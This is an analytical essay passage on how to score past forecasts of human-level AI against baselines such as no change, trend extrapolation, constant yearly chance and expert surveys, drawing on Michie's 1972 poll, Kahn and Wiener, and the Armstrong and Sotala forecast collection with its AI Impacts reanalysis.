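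Branwen was comparing Legg with other people who had written about AI, most of whom had not given probabilities, and he did not calculate a score. He was also judging predictions of when neural networks would take off, a different event from the arrival of human-level AI. Legg does look better than his contemporaries on the take-off. In 2009 he guessed that within ten years networks and related methods would be powerful enough to do the job of the brain's cortex inside a general AI. The transformer appeared eight years later, and by the end of 2019 language models could write passable paragraphs, though few people would have said they matched the cortex.

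Branwen also thought that Legg had been wrong about important things. He attributed about half of Legg's confidence to the growth of computing power and the other half to excitement about discoveries in neuroscience, which researchers were supposed to assemble into a working mind. Legg's 2009 post supports this account. In it, he described what scientists were finding in the brain as "a fairly sensible looking AGI design" and treated the brain's system for learning from reward as a strong hint for engineers. Today's leading models do learn partly from reward, but Branwen points out that the transformer owes very little to neuroscience and that researchers have abandoned or forgotten most of DeepMind's brain-inspired work. None of this affects Legg's Brier score, logarithmic score or CRPS, because all three use only his dates and probabilities.

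## Comparing a forecast with a simple baseline

Legg's scores are informative only when compared with those of an uninformed forecaster who spread the probability evenly over 100 years. Hit rates need the same kind of comparison. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists in nuclear proliferation which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. Excluding answers of exactly 50%, the specialists favored the correct outcome 96% of the time (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023, *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*). But few countries acquire nuclear weapons, so anyone who answered "no" to every question would have been right about 92% of the time.

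Forecasters can raise their hit rate by choosing easy questions. Open Philanthropy's 2019 review gives the example of predicting that the world will have more than 5 billion people in ten years. Forecasters can appear well calibrated just as easily. Someone who gives heads a 50% chance on every toss of a fair coin will be almost perfectly calibrated without being able to predict how any toss will land.

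### The skill score

A baseline is a simple forecast that takes little knowledge or effort to make. The skill score is the fraction by which a considered forecast reduces the baseline's error:

S = 1 − (forecast's error / baseline's error)

A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast as good as the baseline scores 0. A forecast worse than the baseline scores below 0, with no lower limit.

Suppose a forecaster has an average Brier score of 0.20. Someone who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so the forecaster's skill is

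1 − 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.20

The forecaster has removed a fifth of the error, which is a good result. Now suppose that the questions were about rare events, and that about 11% of them happened. Someone who said 11% every time would have scored about 0.10, and the same forecaster's skill is

1 − 0.20 / 0.10 = −1

This forecaster made twice the error of a person who knew only how rare the events were. The grader should average the errors over all the questions before dividing the forecaster's error by the baseline's. Dividing question by question doesn't work because a baseline of "no" has an error of 0 whenever the event doesn't happen, which leaves the ratio undefined.

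The formula also works for quantities. The 1980 forecast of a world population of 6.35 billion in 2000 was about 0.25 billion too high. A baseline of no change from the 4.1 billion of 1975 would have missed by 2 billion, which gives the forecast a skill of 0.88. The population had been growing by about 2% a year, and continuing that rate gives 6.7 billion and a skill of about 0.6. That growth was also about 75 million people a year, and continuing that yearly increase instead gives just under 6 billion. This is closer to the actual population than the forecast was, so the skill falls below zero. All three baselines are simple, so a grader who chose among them after seeing the answer could make the same forecast look very good or worse than the baseline.

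### Five baselines and when they are unfair

The **no change** baseline is the prediction that whatever does not exist yet will still not exist by the deadline. It is a reasonable comparison for forecasts about national borders, which seldom move. It is an unfair one for forecasts about human-level AI, because no forecaster can beat it until the machine arrives and almost any forecaster can beat it afterwards.

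**A continued trend** assumes that a measured quantity will keep growing at its recent rate. Garrett (2015), in *Long-run evolution of the global economy*, uses this baseline as the zero point for scoring a physical model of the world economy. The model, started with data from the 1950s, reproduces the growth of output and energy use between 2000 and 2010 with a skill above 90%. However, Garrett tested the model on outcomes he already knew, which a forecaster cannot do. He also warns against trusting trends too far, noting that clearing skies suggest a sunny day but the day cannot keep getting sunnier. The baseline cannot be applied without measurements, and nobody in the 1960s had a measure of general intelligence in machines.

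**A constant yearly chance** assumes that an event is as likely in one year as in the next. If the yearly chance is h, the probability that the event happens within T years is

P = 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ

If an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, it has a 63.4% chance of happening at least once in a century. Assuming the same chance every year suits accidents better than research, where each year's work builds on the last. The grader also needs a source for h, the yearly chance. Tetlock and his co-authors took their rates from what happened, and they admit that this gave the baseline an unfair advantage, because no one could have known those rates in 1988.

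Using **a survey of contemporaries** as a baseline assumes that other informed people were answering the same question. It is the best guide to whether a forecast was original, but the results depend heavily on whom the surveyors asked. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a vote at a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI, in which 82% thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it. In the paper's own survey, from 2012 and 2013, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that, by 2040, a machine would be able to do most human professions as well as a typical person. The largest group of respondents to that survey came from a conference on general AI.

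A **random-date** baseline compares the forecast with years picked blindly from a range. The grader chooses the range, and that choice can decide the result.

### What computer scientists expected in 1972

One survey is old enough to test forecasts from the 1960s. In 1973 Donald Michie, a leading British AI researcher, published a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. He said almost nothing about the method, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that he may not have run the poll himself. Respondents estimated how many years it would take to build a computer as intelligent as an adult human. Müller and Bostrom read the answers off Michie's graph and labeled the figures as percentages, but the figures add up to 62, so they are almost certainly numbers of people.

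| Years from 1972 | Answers | Share | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 20 | 17 | 27% | 29% |
| 50 | 19 | 31% | 60% |
| More than 50 | 25 | 40% | 100% |

The median answer was 50 years, or 2022. That forecast was very accurate if AGI had arrived by 2023, as Agüera y Arcas thinks, but it was too early under stricter definitions of AGI.

The poll's respondents were much less optimistic than the reputation of early AI suggests. Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* cites Moravec's account of how John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, started Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. Nine years later, only one of the poll's 62 respondents chose ten years. *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace 2015) notes that the best-known collection of early AI predictions contains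 only eleven others from before 1980. The collection consists of public statements, which tend to be more optimistic than surveys. The same forecaster would therefore look more cautious against a baseline of those statements than against the poll.

Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine by the end of 2000 makes a suitable test. To turn the poll into a baseline, treat the share of respondents who expected the machine by a given date as its probability. The options were coarse, and Grace suspects that some people who thought 35 years rounded up to 50, so it seems fair to spread the 50-year answers evenly between 1992 and 2022. The probability by the end of 2000 is then

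29.0% + (8 / 30) × 30.6% = 37.2%

The poll's Brier penalty is 0.138. Good's is 0.260 if "more probable than not" meant 51%, so his skill is

1 − 0.260 / 0.138 = −0.88

But the computer scientists had the advantage of answering seven years after Good, when no such machine had appeared and only 28 years remained. If people in 1965 would have given the same numbers of years, the poll implies 44% for a date 35 years off, and Good's skill rises to −0.32. However, Michie's respondents were considering an ordinary adult's intelligence. They would presumably have given Good's far more capable machine a lower probability, which would reduce his skill.

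The next table scores Good against the other baselines too, counting 35 years from 1965.

| Baseline | Chance by end of 2000 | Brier penalty | Good's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0% | 0 | No score |
| Constant chance of 1% a year | 30% | 0.088 | −1.96 |
| Constant chance of 2% a year | 51% | 0.257 | −0.01 |
| Michie's poll, by calendar date | 37% | 0.138 | −0.88 |
| Michie's poll, by years ahead | 44% | 0.197 | −0.32 |
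| Random date in the next 50 years | 70% | 0.490 | 0.47 |
| Random date in the next 100 years | 35% | 0.123 | −1.12 |

I. J. Good's forecast was almost the same as a constant chance of 2% a year. The poll was close to a constant 1.8% a year, which gives 30% after 20 years and 60% after 50, though it also gives 17% after ten years, when hardly anyone expected success. Good was therefore only slightly bolder than his colleagues. His forecast has positive skill only against random dates drawn from the 50-year range, and there is no particular reason to prefer that range to the 100-year one.

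Müller and Bostrom's survey provides a baseline from nearly the same time as Legg's forecast. Its median answers were a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Spreading the probability evenly between those dates gives 19% by the end of 2026, against Legg's 42%. His skill score on that question is 0.49 if human-level AI has arrived by then and −3.9 if it has not. The second score looks very bad mostly because the baseline's error was tiny. Skill can never rise above 1 but can fall without limit, so a grader should always report both errors beside it.

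A forecast about the method needs a separate baseline. Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches might contribute most to such a machine, and respondents could choose several. About 40% chose artificial neural networks, compared with 48% for cognitive science and 42% each for "integrated cognitive architectures" and algorithms from neuroscience. The survey began in November 2012, just after the ImageNet contest, and even then only a minority chose neural networks. That makes Good's remark about "artificial neural circuitry" look better, though opinion may have been quite different in 1965, when perceptrons still attracted money and attention.

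### Why computing forecasts did better than the rest

Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000* in 1967. It lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale, and counted a forecast as right if its average rating fell within the top two grades. About 45% were right by this standard. When he divided the list into nine fields, about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, while the share in every other field was below about 50%.

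The four best-rated forecasts were cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and many uses for lasers. Of the four worst-rated, two were about human hibernation, one was about using nuclear explosives for mining and similar jobs, and one was about cheap defence against missiles.

Muehlhauser (2017) objects that nobody polled experts in 1967 about the same 100 innovations, so it is hard to tell how obvious each one was. Kahn and Wiener's confidence is easier to judge. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates, and they listed 25 "less likely" innovations at even odds, give or take a factor of five, or roughly 17% to 83%. The innovations on the main list should therefore have had probabilities above 83%, and Muehlhauser concludes that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident.

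A skill score shows how much this differed by field. If Kahn and Wiener gave every innovation 90%, their average Brier score was

0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9² = 0.45

Compared with always forecasting 50%, that score gives a skill of −0.80. In computers and communication, where 80% of the forecasts were right, the Brier score was 0.17 and the skill was 0.32. Both results assume the forecasters were 90% confident, but the gap between the fields would remain if their confidence were somewhat lower.

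Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found a similar pattern. They took 81 forecasts for about 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a war novel. Ten senior US Army scientists made 637 assessments, with partial credit for forecasts that were partly true. A technology counted as available if anyone in the world had a fully tested prototype, was selling it, or was using it even experimentally. Accuracy averaged 0.76 overall, 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information, and 0.65 for those with physical effects, such as guns, armour and vehicles. A gap that large between the two groups would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.004, or 0.035 if a half-true forecast counts as a miss).

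### Why the success rates do not compare

Other studies give very different numbers. Kott and Perconti summarise a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, in which 38–39% of technology forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those for eleven years or more. They also describe a 2011 study by Parente and Anderson-Parente. In 1981, forecasters had predicted that nine of 18 possible developments in mental health care would happen and the other nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) had proved right.

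| Study | Forecasts | Counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations, for 33 years ahead | Average rating in the top two of five grades | 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technologies with a stated year | Arrived within 30% of the time forecast, early or late | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 18 developments in mental health care, for 30 years ahead | Happened or not, as predicted | 72% |
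| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies, for 20–30 years ahead | Available by about 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

Kott and Perconti describe their 76% as far higher than the 14%, but the two figures measure different things. If someone in 1995 forecast a technology for 2020 and it appeared in 2005, Kott and Perconti would mark the forecast right because the technology existed by 2020. Fye and colleagues would mark it wrong because the technology appeared 15 years early, and they would allow an error of only 30% of 25 years, or seven and a half years.

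One set of forecasts can yield several success rates. Kott and Perconti's 76% becomes 81% if every forecast that was at least half true counts as right, and 89% if a forecast counts as right when its technology is still a promising area of research. Kott and Perconti also deleted caveats such as "it is possible, if sufficient progress is made", which turned cautious remarks into firm predictions. They did not count important technologies that their five sources had failed to predict.

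The 72% score for the mental health care forecasts is hard to judge without a baseline. Coin tosses would get 13 or more out of 18 right only about 5% of the time, so the forecasters probably did better than guessing. But they may have done worse than someone who expected nothing to change. If all five mistakes were developments they wrongly expected, only four of the 18 developments happened, and always saying "no" would have scored 78%. If all five were developments they wrongly ruled out, 14 happened, and always saying "no" would have scored only 22%.

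### Doubts about random baselines

Fye and colleagues compared their results with random forecasts, as did Mullins in the 2018 follow-up study of longer forecasts that Muehlhauser commissioned. Muehlhauser found neither comparison convincing. Random guessing is a clear baseline when a question has a fixed set of answers, but old technology forecasts rarely come with one. For example, if a country's borders can expand, shrink or stay the same, a random guess will be right a third of the time.

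The 30% rule illustrates the problem. If a technology arrives after 15 years, a forecast succeeds if it named a date between

15 / 1.3 = 11.5 and 15 / 0.7 = 21.4

years ahead. That is a span of about ten years. Random dates drawn from the next 30 years would succeed a third of the time, while dates drawn from the next 100 would succeed a tenth of the time. A success rate of 14% is much worse than chance by one baseline and better than chance by the other.

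Muehlhauser also objected that Mullins's study treated every forecast as a claim that something would first happen in about a certain year. One forecast from 1977 was that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000. Under that reading, it could be graded wrong because cars reached 27 too early, even if they averaged 28 in 2000. He advised against drawing major conclusions from the study, but thought its collection of forecasts could be useful to someone who graded them differently.

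### A study with real baselines

Tetlock's forecasters gave probabilities, so their forecasts can be given a proper skill score. There were 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. All judged nuclear proliferation, and the 1997 group also judged which countries' borders would change. The table gives their skill over 25 years, calculated from the published Brier scores, which are rounded to two decimal places. The last baseline is a constant forecast equal to the event's true frequency, which was 12% for proliferation and 23% for border changes.

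| Forecasters | Brier score | Skill against 50% | Skill against no change | Skill against true frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation, specialists | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Proliferation, others | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Borders, specialists | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Borders, others | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.12 |

The proliferation specialists did well even against a baseline built with hindsight, but specialists in border disputes did no better than anyone else.

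The results also show that error can grow without a loss of skill. The proliferation specialists' Brier score rose from 0.02 at five years to 0.05 at 25, but their skill rose from about zero to 0.50. Very little happened in the first five years, so the true-frequency baseline also scored 0.02 at that point. By 25 years, the baseline's error had grown to 0.10, twice the specialists' error.

This is the best evidence so far that anyone can forecast world politics 25 years ahead, but the sample was small and the subjects were unusually favourable. Tetlock and his colleagues acknowledge that they chose things that change slowly to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, attributes the high accuracy to some mixture of easy questions and gifted forecasters. Human-level AI is much harder to forecast because it has never happened, so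 there is no past frequency to start from.

### Does a falling price of compute make a forecast easy?

Albright thought computing forecasts had done well because computers were already getting steadily and obviously cheaper and more capable in 1967. Kott and Perconti were less sure what explained their own result. If Albright is right, connectionists' forecasts of computing power should be among their most reliable, but they should also earn less credit, because simply extending the existing trend would have done well too.

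Legg's forecast that supercomputers would reach 10¹⁸ operations per second by 2020 can be tested in this way. Between 1993 and 2009, the speed of the fastest machine had grown by about 87% a year. Eleven more years at that rate gives about 1.75 × 10¹⁸, and the actual figure was 4.4 × 10¹⁷. Measured in powers of ten, the trend missed by 0.60 and Legg by 0.36, so his skill was

1 − 0.36 / 0.60 = 0.40

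The forecast's skill score was 0.85 against a baseline of no change. The forecaster had correctly allowed for some slowdown. Bostrom extended the existing trend to estimate when supercomputers would be as powerful as the brain. His dates were accurate, but they have roughly no skill against a baseline that extends the same trend. He would score better against the people who told Legg in 1990 and 2000 that such growth could not last. A forecaster deserves some credit for trusting a well-known trend when other informed people expect it to end.

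Albright's 80% figure does not apply to forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. Cheap communication and office computers depended mostly on price, while human-level AI also required a learning method that could use the extra computing power. Someone who gave the hardware an 80% chance of arriving on time, and a 50% chance of being enough if it did, should have given the whole forecast only a 40% chance.

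Connectionists benefit from more than fast machines in Albright's explanation. He argued that falling costs make experiments cheaper and let more people contribute, which speeds up innovation. That fits the 2012 ImageNet result, which took only three researchers and two graphics cards. But we can't use his explanation to predict when someone will discover a good enough method. The trend he describes was already visible when Michie's respondents answered in 1972, and their estimates still ranged from ten years to more than fifty.

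## Which forecasts get counted, and how much is luck

Comparing a forecast with a baseline can show whether it was good, but not whether it was typical. People mostly remember forecasts that came true or failed amusingly, so a fair score needs a list of forecasts chosen without looking at the outcomes.

Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) names 23 people whose deadlines for AI passed unmet, 22 of whom had expected progress too soon. Most of this imbalance comes from how the site chose its entries, so it doesn't prove that AI forecasters are too optimistic. A deadline usually passes unmet because the forecaster expected something too early. Someone who said in 2000 that machines would need a century to write a decent essay was just as wrong, but wouldn't be on the list because their deadline hasn't passed.

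Serious reviews can have the same problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) judges the early field by its "most visible predictions", which underestimated how complex perception and common sense are. Less visible predictions were often better. In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote that simulating networks of nerve cells was important work with "a long-range future". He did not expect spectacular results within a decade or two unless there was a breakthrough in neurophysiology (reprinted by Coefficient Giving). Although it makes a dull anecdote, this was one of the better forecasts of the 1960s, because backpropagation revived neural networks 23 years later.

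### Drawing up a list without looking at outcomes

One way to choose which forecasts to count is to use a fixed list with a written entry rule. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* includes public analyses that predict when human-level AI will exist and give substantial reasons, regardless of whether the forecast came true. However, it excludes arguments that AI is impossible, so it leaves out the most pessimistic people.

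A grader can instead take every forecast in one publication, as Armstrong's volunteers did with Kurzweil's book, so that the author's failures count along with the successes. This works well for judging one person, but somebody still has to choose the book. Graders tend to choose famous authors, as Luu and Karnofsky did, and an author may have become famous because of a lucky forecast.

The third option is to ask everyone in a field at a given date. Michie's 1972 poll comes closest among the early sources, and MIRI, a research institute concerned with advanced AI, considers it more representative than most later surveys. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran a much larger survey for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, collecting forecasts in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. They also checked whether respondents differed from non-respondents.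 Smaller surveys leave more room for such differences. Müller and Bostrom describe a survey at a 2011 conference that only 35 people answered, 41% of those asked.

Even a perfect survey of a field can produce dates that are too early, because people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join the field. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* compares researchers who work on general AI with other AI researchers and finds that the first group's median date is about two decades earlier. Some of that gap could exist because the first group is better informed, so the bias is probably no larger than the gap.

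Surveys are best for judging a field, because a single author's book is weak evidence of what other researchers believed. But anonymous survey answers cannot show whether a particular person, such as Legg or Kurzweil, had skill, so a person's complete publications are best for that.

### The 2012 collection

The best-known collection of AI forecasts came from a literature search paid for by MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter found 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave some date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala analysed them in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012).

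Few of the 95 forecasts stated a simple date, so Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% probability, and the median answer of a survey. Some forecasts were about machines slightly below or far above human level, and he left those dates unadjusted. He also had to judge whether phrases like "during this century" meant a range or a deadline.

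These rules can matter a great deal. In 1977, John McCarthy said that success would take five to 500 years, which puts the midpoint at 2229. But someone who gives a range like that is probably thinking in multiples, and the midpoint would then be 50 years, or 2027, because 50 is ten times five and a tenth of 500.

The dates in the collection varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between forecasts were common. Seven were later than 2100, including Armstrong's own forecast of 2207. He admits in *AI timeline prediction data* that he no longer stands by it. Armstrong and colleagues report that the standard deviation was 26 years without those seven.

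Armstrong and Sotala also tested two popular jokes about AI forecasters. One is that they expect AI just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, which gives the joke little support. The other is that AI is always about twenty years away. This joke had more support, since 34 of the 95 forecasts (36%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead.

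Armstrong and Sotala then compared 62 forecasts by experts with 33 by non-experts. The 16-to-25-year range contained 34% of the expert forecasts and 39% of the non-expert ones, and the two distributions looked much the same. The 15 forecasts that had already failed were distributed similarly. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise made no visible difference, and that recent forecasts probably suffered from the same errors as the failed ones.

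### What the reanalysis changed

The research group AI Impacts later cleaned the collection and interpreted the dates differently. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* contains 65 forecasts instead of 95. The group removed survey results, duplicates, forecasts that were not about general AI, and repeat forecasts that the same person had made within ten years. It also added a few that the original search had missed.

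Armstrong's midpoint rule could place "in about 100 years" and "within 100 years" 50 years apart, although people who say them probably mean similar things. AI Impacts instead recorded the first year in which a statement implied that AI was more likely than not, the last year in which it implied that AI was less likely than not, or both. The medians were 2037 and 2033 respectively. Under Armstrong's rule, the median was 2030 both before and after bad entries were removed, so the new reading changed the median more than removing those entries did.

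Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was based on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. They had apparently used a column that recorded how each forecaster reached a date, and took "expert authority" to mean that the forecaster was an expert. As a result, I. J. Good, Kurzweil, Moravec and Brooks were in both groups, depending on whether they had explained their reasoning on a particular occasion. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

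AI Impacts sorted the forecasters by occupation, and Armstrong recalculated how far ahead each group tended to look.

| Group | Median date, forecasts since 2000 | 10–25 years ahead, all forecasts | Over 75 years ahead, all forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2030 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

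The groups now look quite different, though the medians for futurists and others are based on only six forecasts each. The table does not show who was more accurate. A group's typical date can differ from the others' because its members know more, because optimists joined it, or because its members read one another's work.

Comparing the failed forecasts with the whole collection was also misleading, because short forecasts fail first. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person forecast AI in ten years, another in twenty and another in thirty. By 2012, six of the nine predicted dates had passed: three from ten-year forecasts, two from twenty-year forecasts and one from a thirty-year forecast. The failed forecasts should therefore be shorter on average than the full set, even if people's forecasting habits never change.

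AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* argues that if the two sets look alike, recent forecasters must have behaved differently from earlier ones. But it also reports that forecasts from before and after 2000 have similar distributions. The collection contains only 15 failures, so chance may explain the conflict.

The forecasts support only a weaker version of the idea that AI is always twenty years away. About 36% of the cleaned forecasts were for 10 to 25 years ahead, which is a wider range than Armstrong and Sotala used. A cluster alone is not suspicious, because forecasts will cluster around twenty years if many informed people think the technology is about that far off. It would be more suspicious if the distance stayed the same for decades, but this collection is a poor test of that because most of its forecasts come from a single twenty-year period.

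The cleaned collection still leans towards early dates. Someone who expects AI in ten years has a more exciting book to write than someone who expects it in two hundred. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* reports that the original search also recorded Kurzweil's side of his bet with Kapor as a forecast, but not Kapor's. In another case, a group was apparently asked whether AI would come within 70 years, much later or never, and the search recorded only the first answer. AI Impacts has tried to correct such errors. Based on a comparison with surveys, it estimates that the tendency to publish short forecasts makes the median less than a decade too early.

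People who said AI was impossible aren't counted either, because they gave no date. Armstrong (2012), in *AI timeline predictions*, found no forecasts made before the 1990s that put AI more than fifty years away, and noted that sceptics in the early days of computing had tended to call AI impossible instead.

### Simon and Minsky

The most famous failures in early AI belong to Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky. In a 1957 lecture, Simon and his colleague Allen Newell said that machines which think, learn and create already existed. They made four forecasts for the next ten years:

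- a computer would be the world chess champion
- a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem
- a computer would write music that critics valued
- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about programs.

None of the ten-year forecasts in Simon and Newell's 1957 lecture had come true by the end of 1967. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 40 years after the lecture, four times as long as they had allowed for the chess forecast. Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that psychologists and mathematicians heavily criticized the speech at the time. Simon and Newell also predicted that machines would handle the full range of human problems "in a visible future" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020), but this forecast has no date to grade.

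In 1960, Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Coefficient Giving doubts that he meant human-level AI, because he also expected people to keep an advantage in rough manual work and face-to-face services. But he was describing an economic advantage, and people can keep jobs that machines are able to do if the machines are more valuable elsewhere. He seems to have meant his claim about capability literally, and it had not come true by 1980.

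Minsky was vaguer. In 1961, aged 33, he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. He died in 2016, before any machine had done so, but by saying "may" he had committed himself to very little. In 1967 he was convinced that people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that forecast failed between 1992 and 1997.

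Minsky may not have made his best-known forecast. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him in *Life* magazine as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and others Darrach interviewed also accused him of inventing quotations. The article also gets Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". A grader should leave the quotation out of Minsky's score, or at least report the score with and without it. The 2012 collection also included a forecast under Darrach's name, and he was counted as an expert because of the misread column.

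Simon's twenty years lies in the middle of the 16-to-25-year range, and Minsky's generation lies at its far end or just beyond. Both were early by the standards of the cleaned collection, but so were their contemporaries in it. All six of its forecasts from before 1980 were for less than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability of this would be

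(1/2)⁶ = 1.6%

That makes a real difference likely, although the figure is weaker evidence if AI Impacts noticed the pattern before choosing 1980 as the cut-off. Michie's poll, with its median of 50 years, does not show the pattern.

Neither Simon nor Minsky was forecasting the success of neural networks. Simon built symbolic programs with Newell, and Minsky co-wrote the best-known critique of perceptrons. Their failed forecasts are evidence about optimism in early AI, but they should not count against Rosenblatt or any other connectionist.

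### How many hits to expect from luck

Suppose 60 people with no forecasting skill each name a different year in a 60-year period, and the event happens near the middle. If a grader counts any forecast within three years of the true date as a hit, the hits span seven years, so seven people will have one. Articles may later credit each of them with foresight.

If the 60 people choose years at random instead, they will still average about seven hits, and the chance that nobody succeeds is

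(53/60)⁶⁰ = 0.06%

The existence of one successful forecaster is therefore almost no evidence that anyone in the field had skill.

A hit does say something about the person who made it, and Bayes' rule shows how much. Let s be the share of forecasters who have skill, a the chance that a skilled forecaster gets a hit, and b the chance that an unskilled one does. The probability that someone with a hit has skill is

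P = sa / (sa + (1 − s)b)

Suppose that a grader thinks one forecaster in ten has skill, and that skilled forecasters get within three years half the time. Luck gives the others a chance of 7/60, or 11.7%. Then

P = 0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.117) = 32%

One hit raises the probability that a forecaster has skill from 10% to 32%, so the forecaster was still probably lucky. A second, independent hit would raise it to 67%. If only one forecaster in a hundred has skill, a single hit raises the probability to just 4%.

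The calculation assumes that skilled people are more likely to get a hit, which can be false for surprising events. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) argue that someone who correctly predicts an extreme outcome is probably relying on intuition and ignoring much of the available information. Their evidence includes three years of interest-rate and inflation forecasts in the *Wall Street Journal*. The experts who had won by going against the consensus were the worst forecasters over the long run, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*.

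Suppose 5% of careful forecasters predict a technology's unexpected success, compared with 20% of those who get excited about every new technology. If the two groups are the same size, someone who predicted the success has only a 20% chance of being a careful forecaster. So a grader who finds an early enthusiast for neural networks should check what else that person was enthusiastic about. Economic forecasts are an imperfect guide here because economic forecasters get feedback every quarter and their consensus is based on plenty of data.

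### When forecasters copy one another

Forecasts from 60 people are not always independent. The 60 people might belong to six groups of ten, with everyone in a group using the same method and therefore naming the same year. The expected number of hits would still be seven, but hits would come in multiples of ten. There would be a 48% chance that nobody gets a hit and a 52% chance that at least ten people do.

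Ten successful forecasts are much stronger evidence for the method they share if they are independent. In the previous example, a hit multiplied the odds of skill by 0.5/0.117, or about 4.3. Ten independent hits would multiply the odds by about two million, but ten copies of one successful forecast would together multiply them by only 4.3.

When forecasters copy only partly, a useful approximation for the number of independent forecasts is

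n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where n is the number of forecasters and r is the average correlation between their errors. If 60 people's errors have a correlation of 0.3, they provide about as much information as three independent forecasters.

Many forecasts in real collections draw on shared thinking. Coefficient Giving traces 46 of the 65 forecasts in the cleaned collection to three sources: five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012, which included Legg's. The original search found only three individual forecasts made between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. All three projected the growth of computing power forward until it matched an estimate of the brain's. If that method worked, the three together would deserve credit for one good idea, and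 perhaps a little more for their different estimates of the brain's computing power.

### When the date keeps moving

Forecasters can also improve their odds by making several forecasts. Someone who names three well-separated years over a career has a 35% chance of landing within three years of the event by luck, compared with 11.7% for a single forecast. Counting only the best forecast rewards repeated guessing, but counting only the first gives people no credit for revising their forecasts as they learn.

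It is fairer to score each forecast for as long as it stood. Suppose that someone said 2010 in 1990, changed it to 2025 in 2005 and to 2040 in 2020, and that the event happened in 2030. The three forecasts missed by 20, 5 and 10 years, and stood for 15, 15 and 10 years. The average error is

(15 × 20 + 15 × 5 + 10 × 10) / 40 = 11.9 years

A forecaster who said 2045 throughout would have an error of 15 years. The forecaster who kept moving the date did slightly better, but not nearly as well as the 5-year error of their best forecast suggests. If a forecaster gave probabilities, the grader can average a proper score in the same way.

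I. J. Good changed his predicted date more than his 1965 paper shows. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, if one came within a century. That gives 1979, with a range from 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978 for machines that would start an explosion of scientific progress. His 1965 forecast of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 is compatible with both dates. If he still expected it around 1978, he should have given much more than a 51% chance to its arrival by 2000, and the Brier penalty of 0.26 is too low. By 1970 he expected the machine in about 1994, give or take ten years.

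A later date is not necessarily a sign of bad forecasting. Suppose that an event has a constant 3% chance of happening each year. The halfway date is then always about 23 years away:

ln 0.5 / ln 0.97 = 22.8 years

A forecaster who believed this would make the predicted date one year later every year and still be consistent. AI Impacts makes the same point about forecasts that look alike in different decades. But such a forecaster has to admit a lot of uncertainty, including a 10% chance that the event is more than 75 years away.

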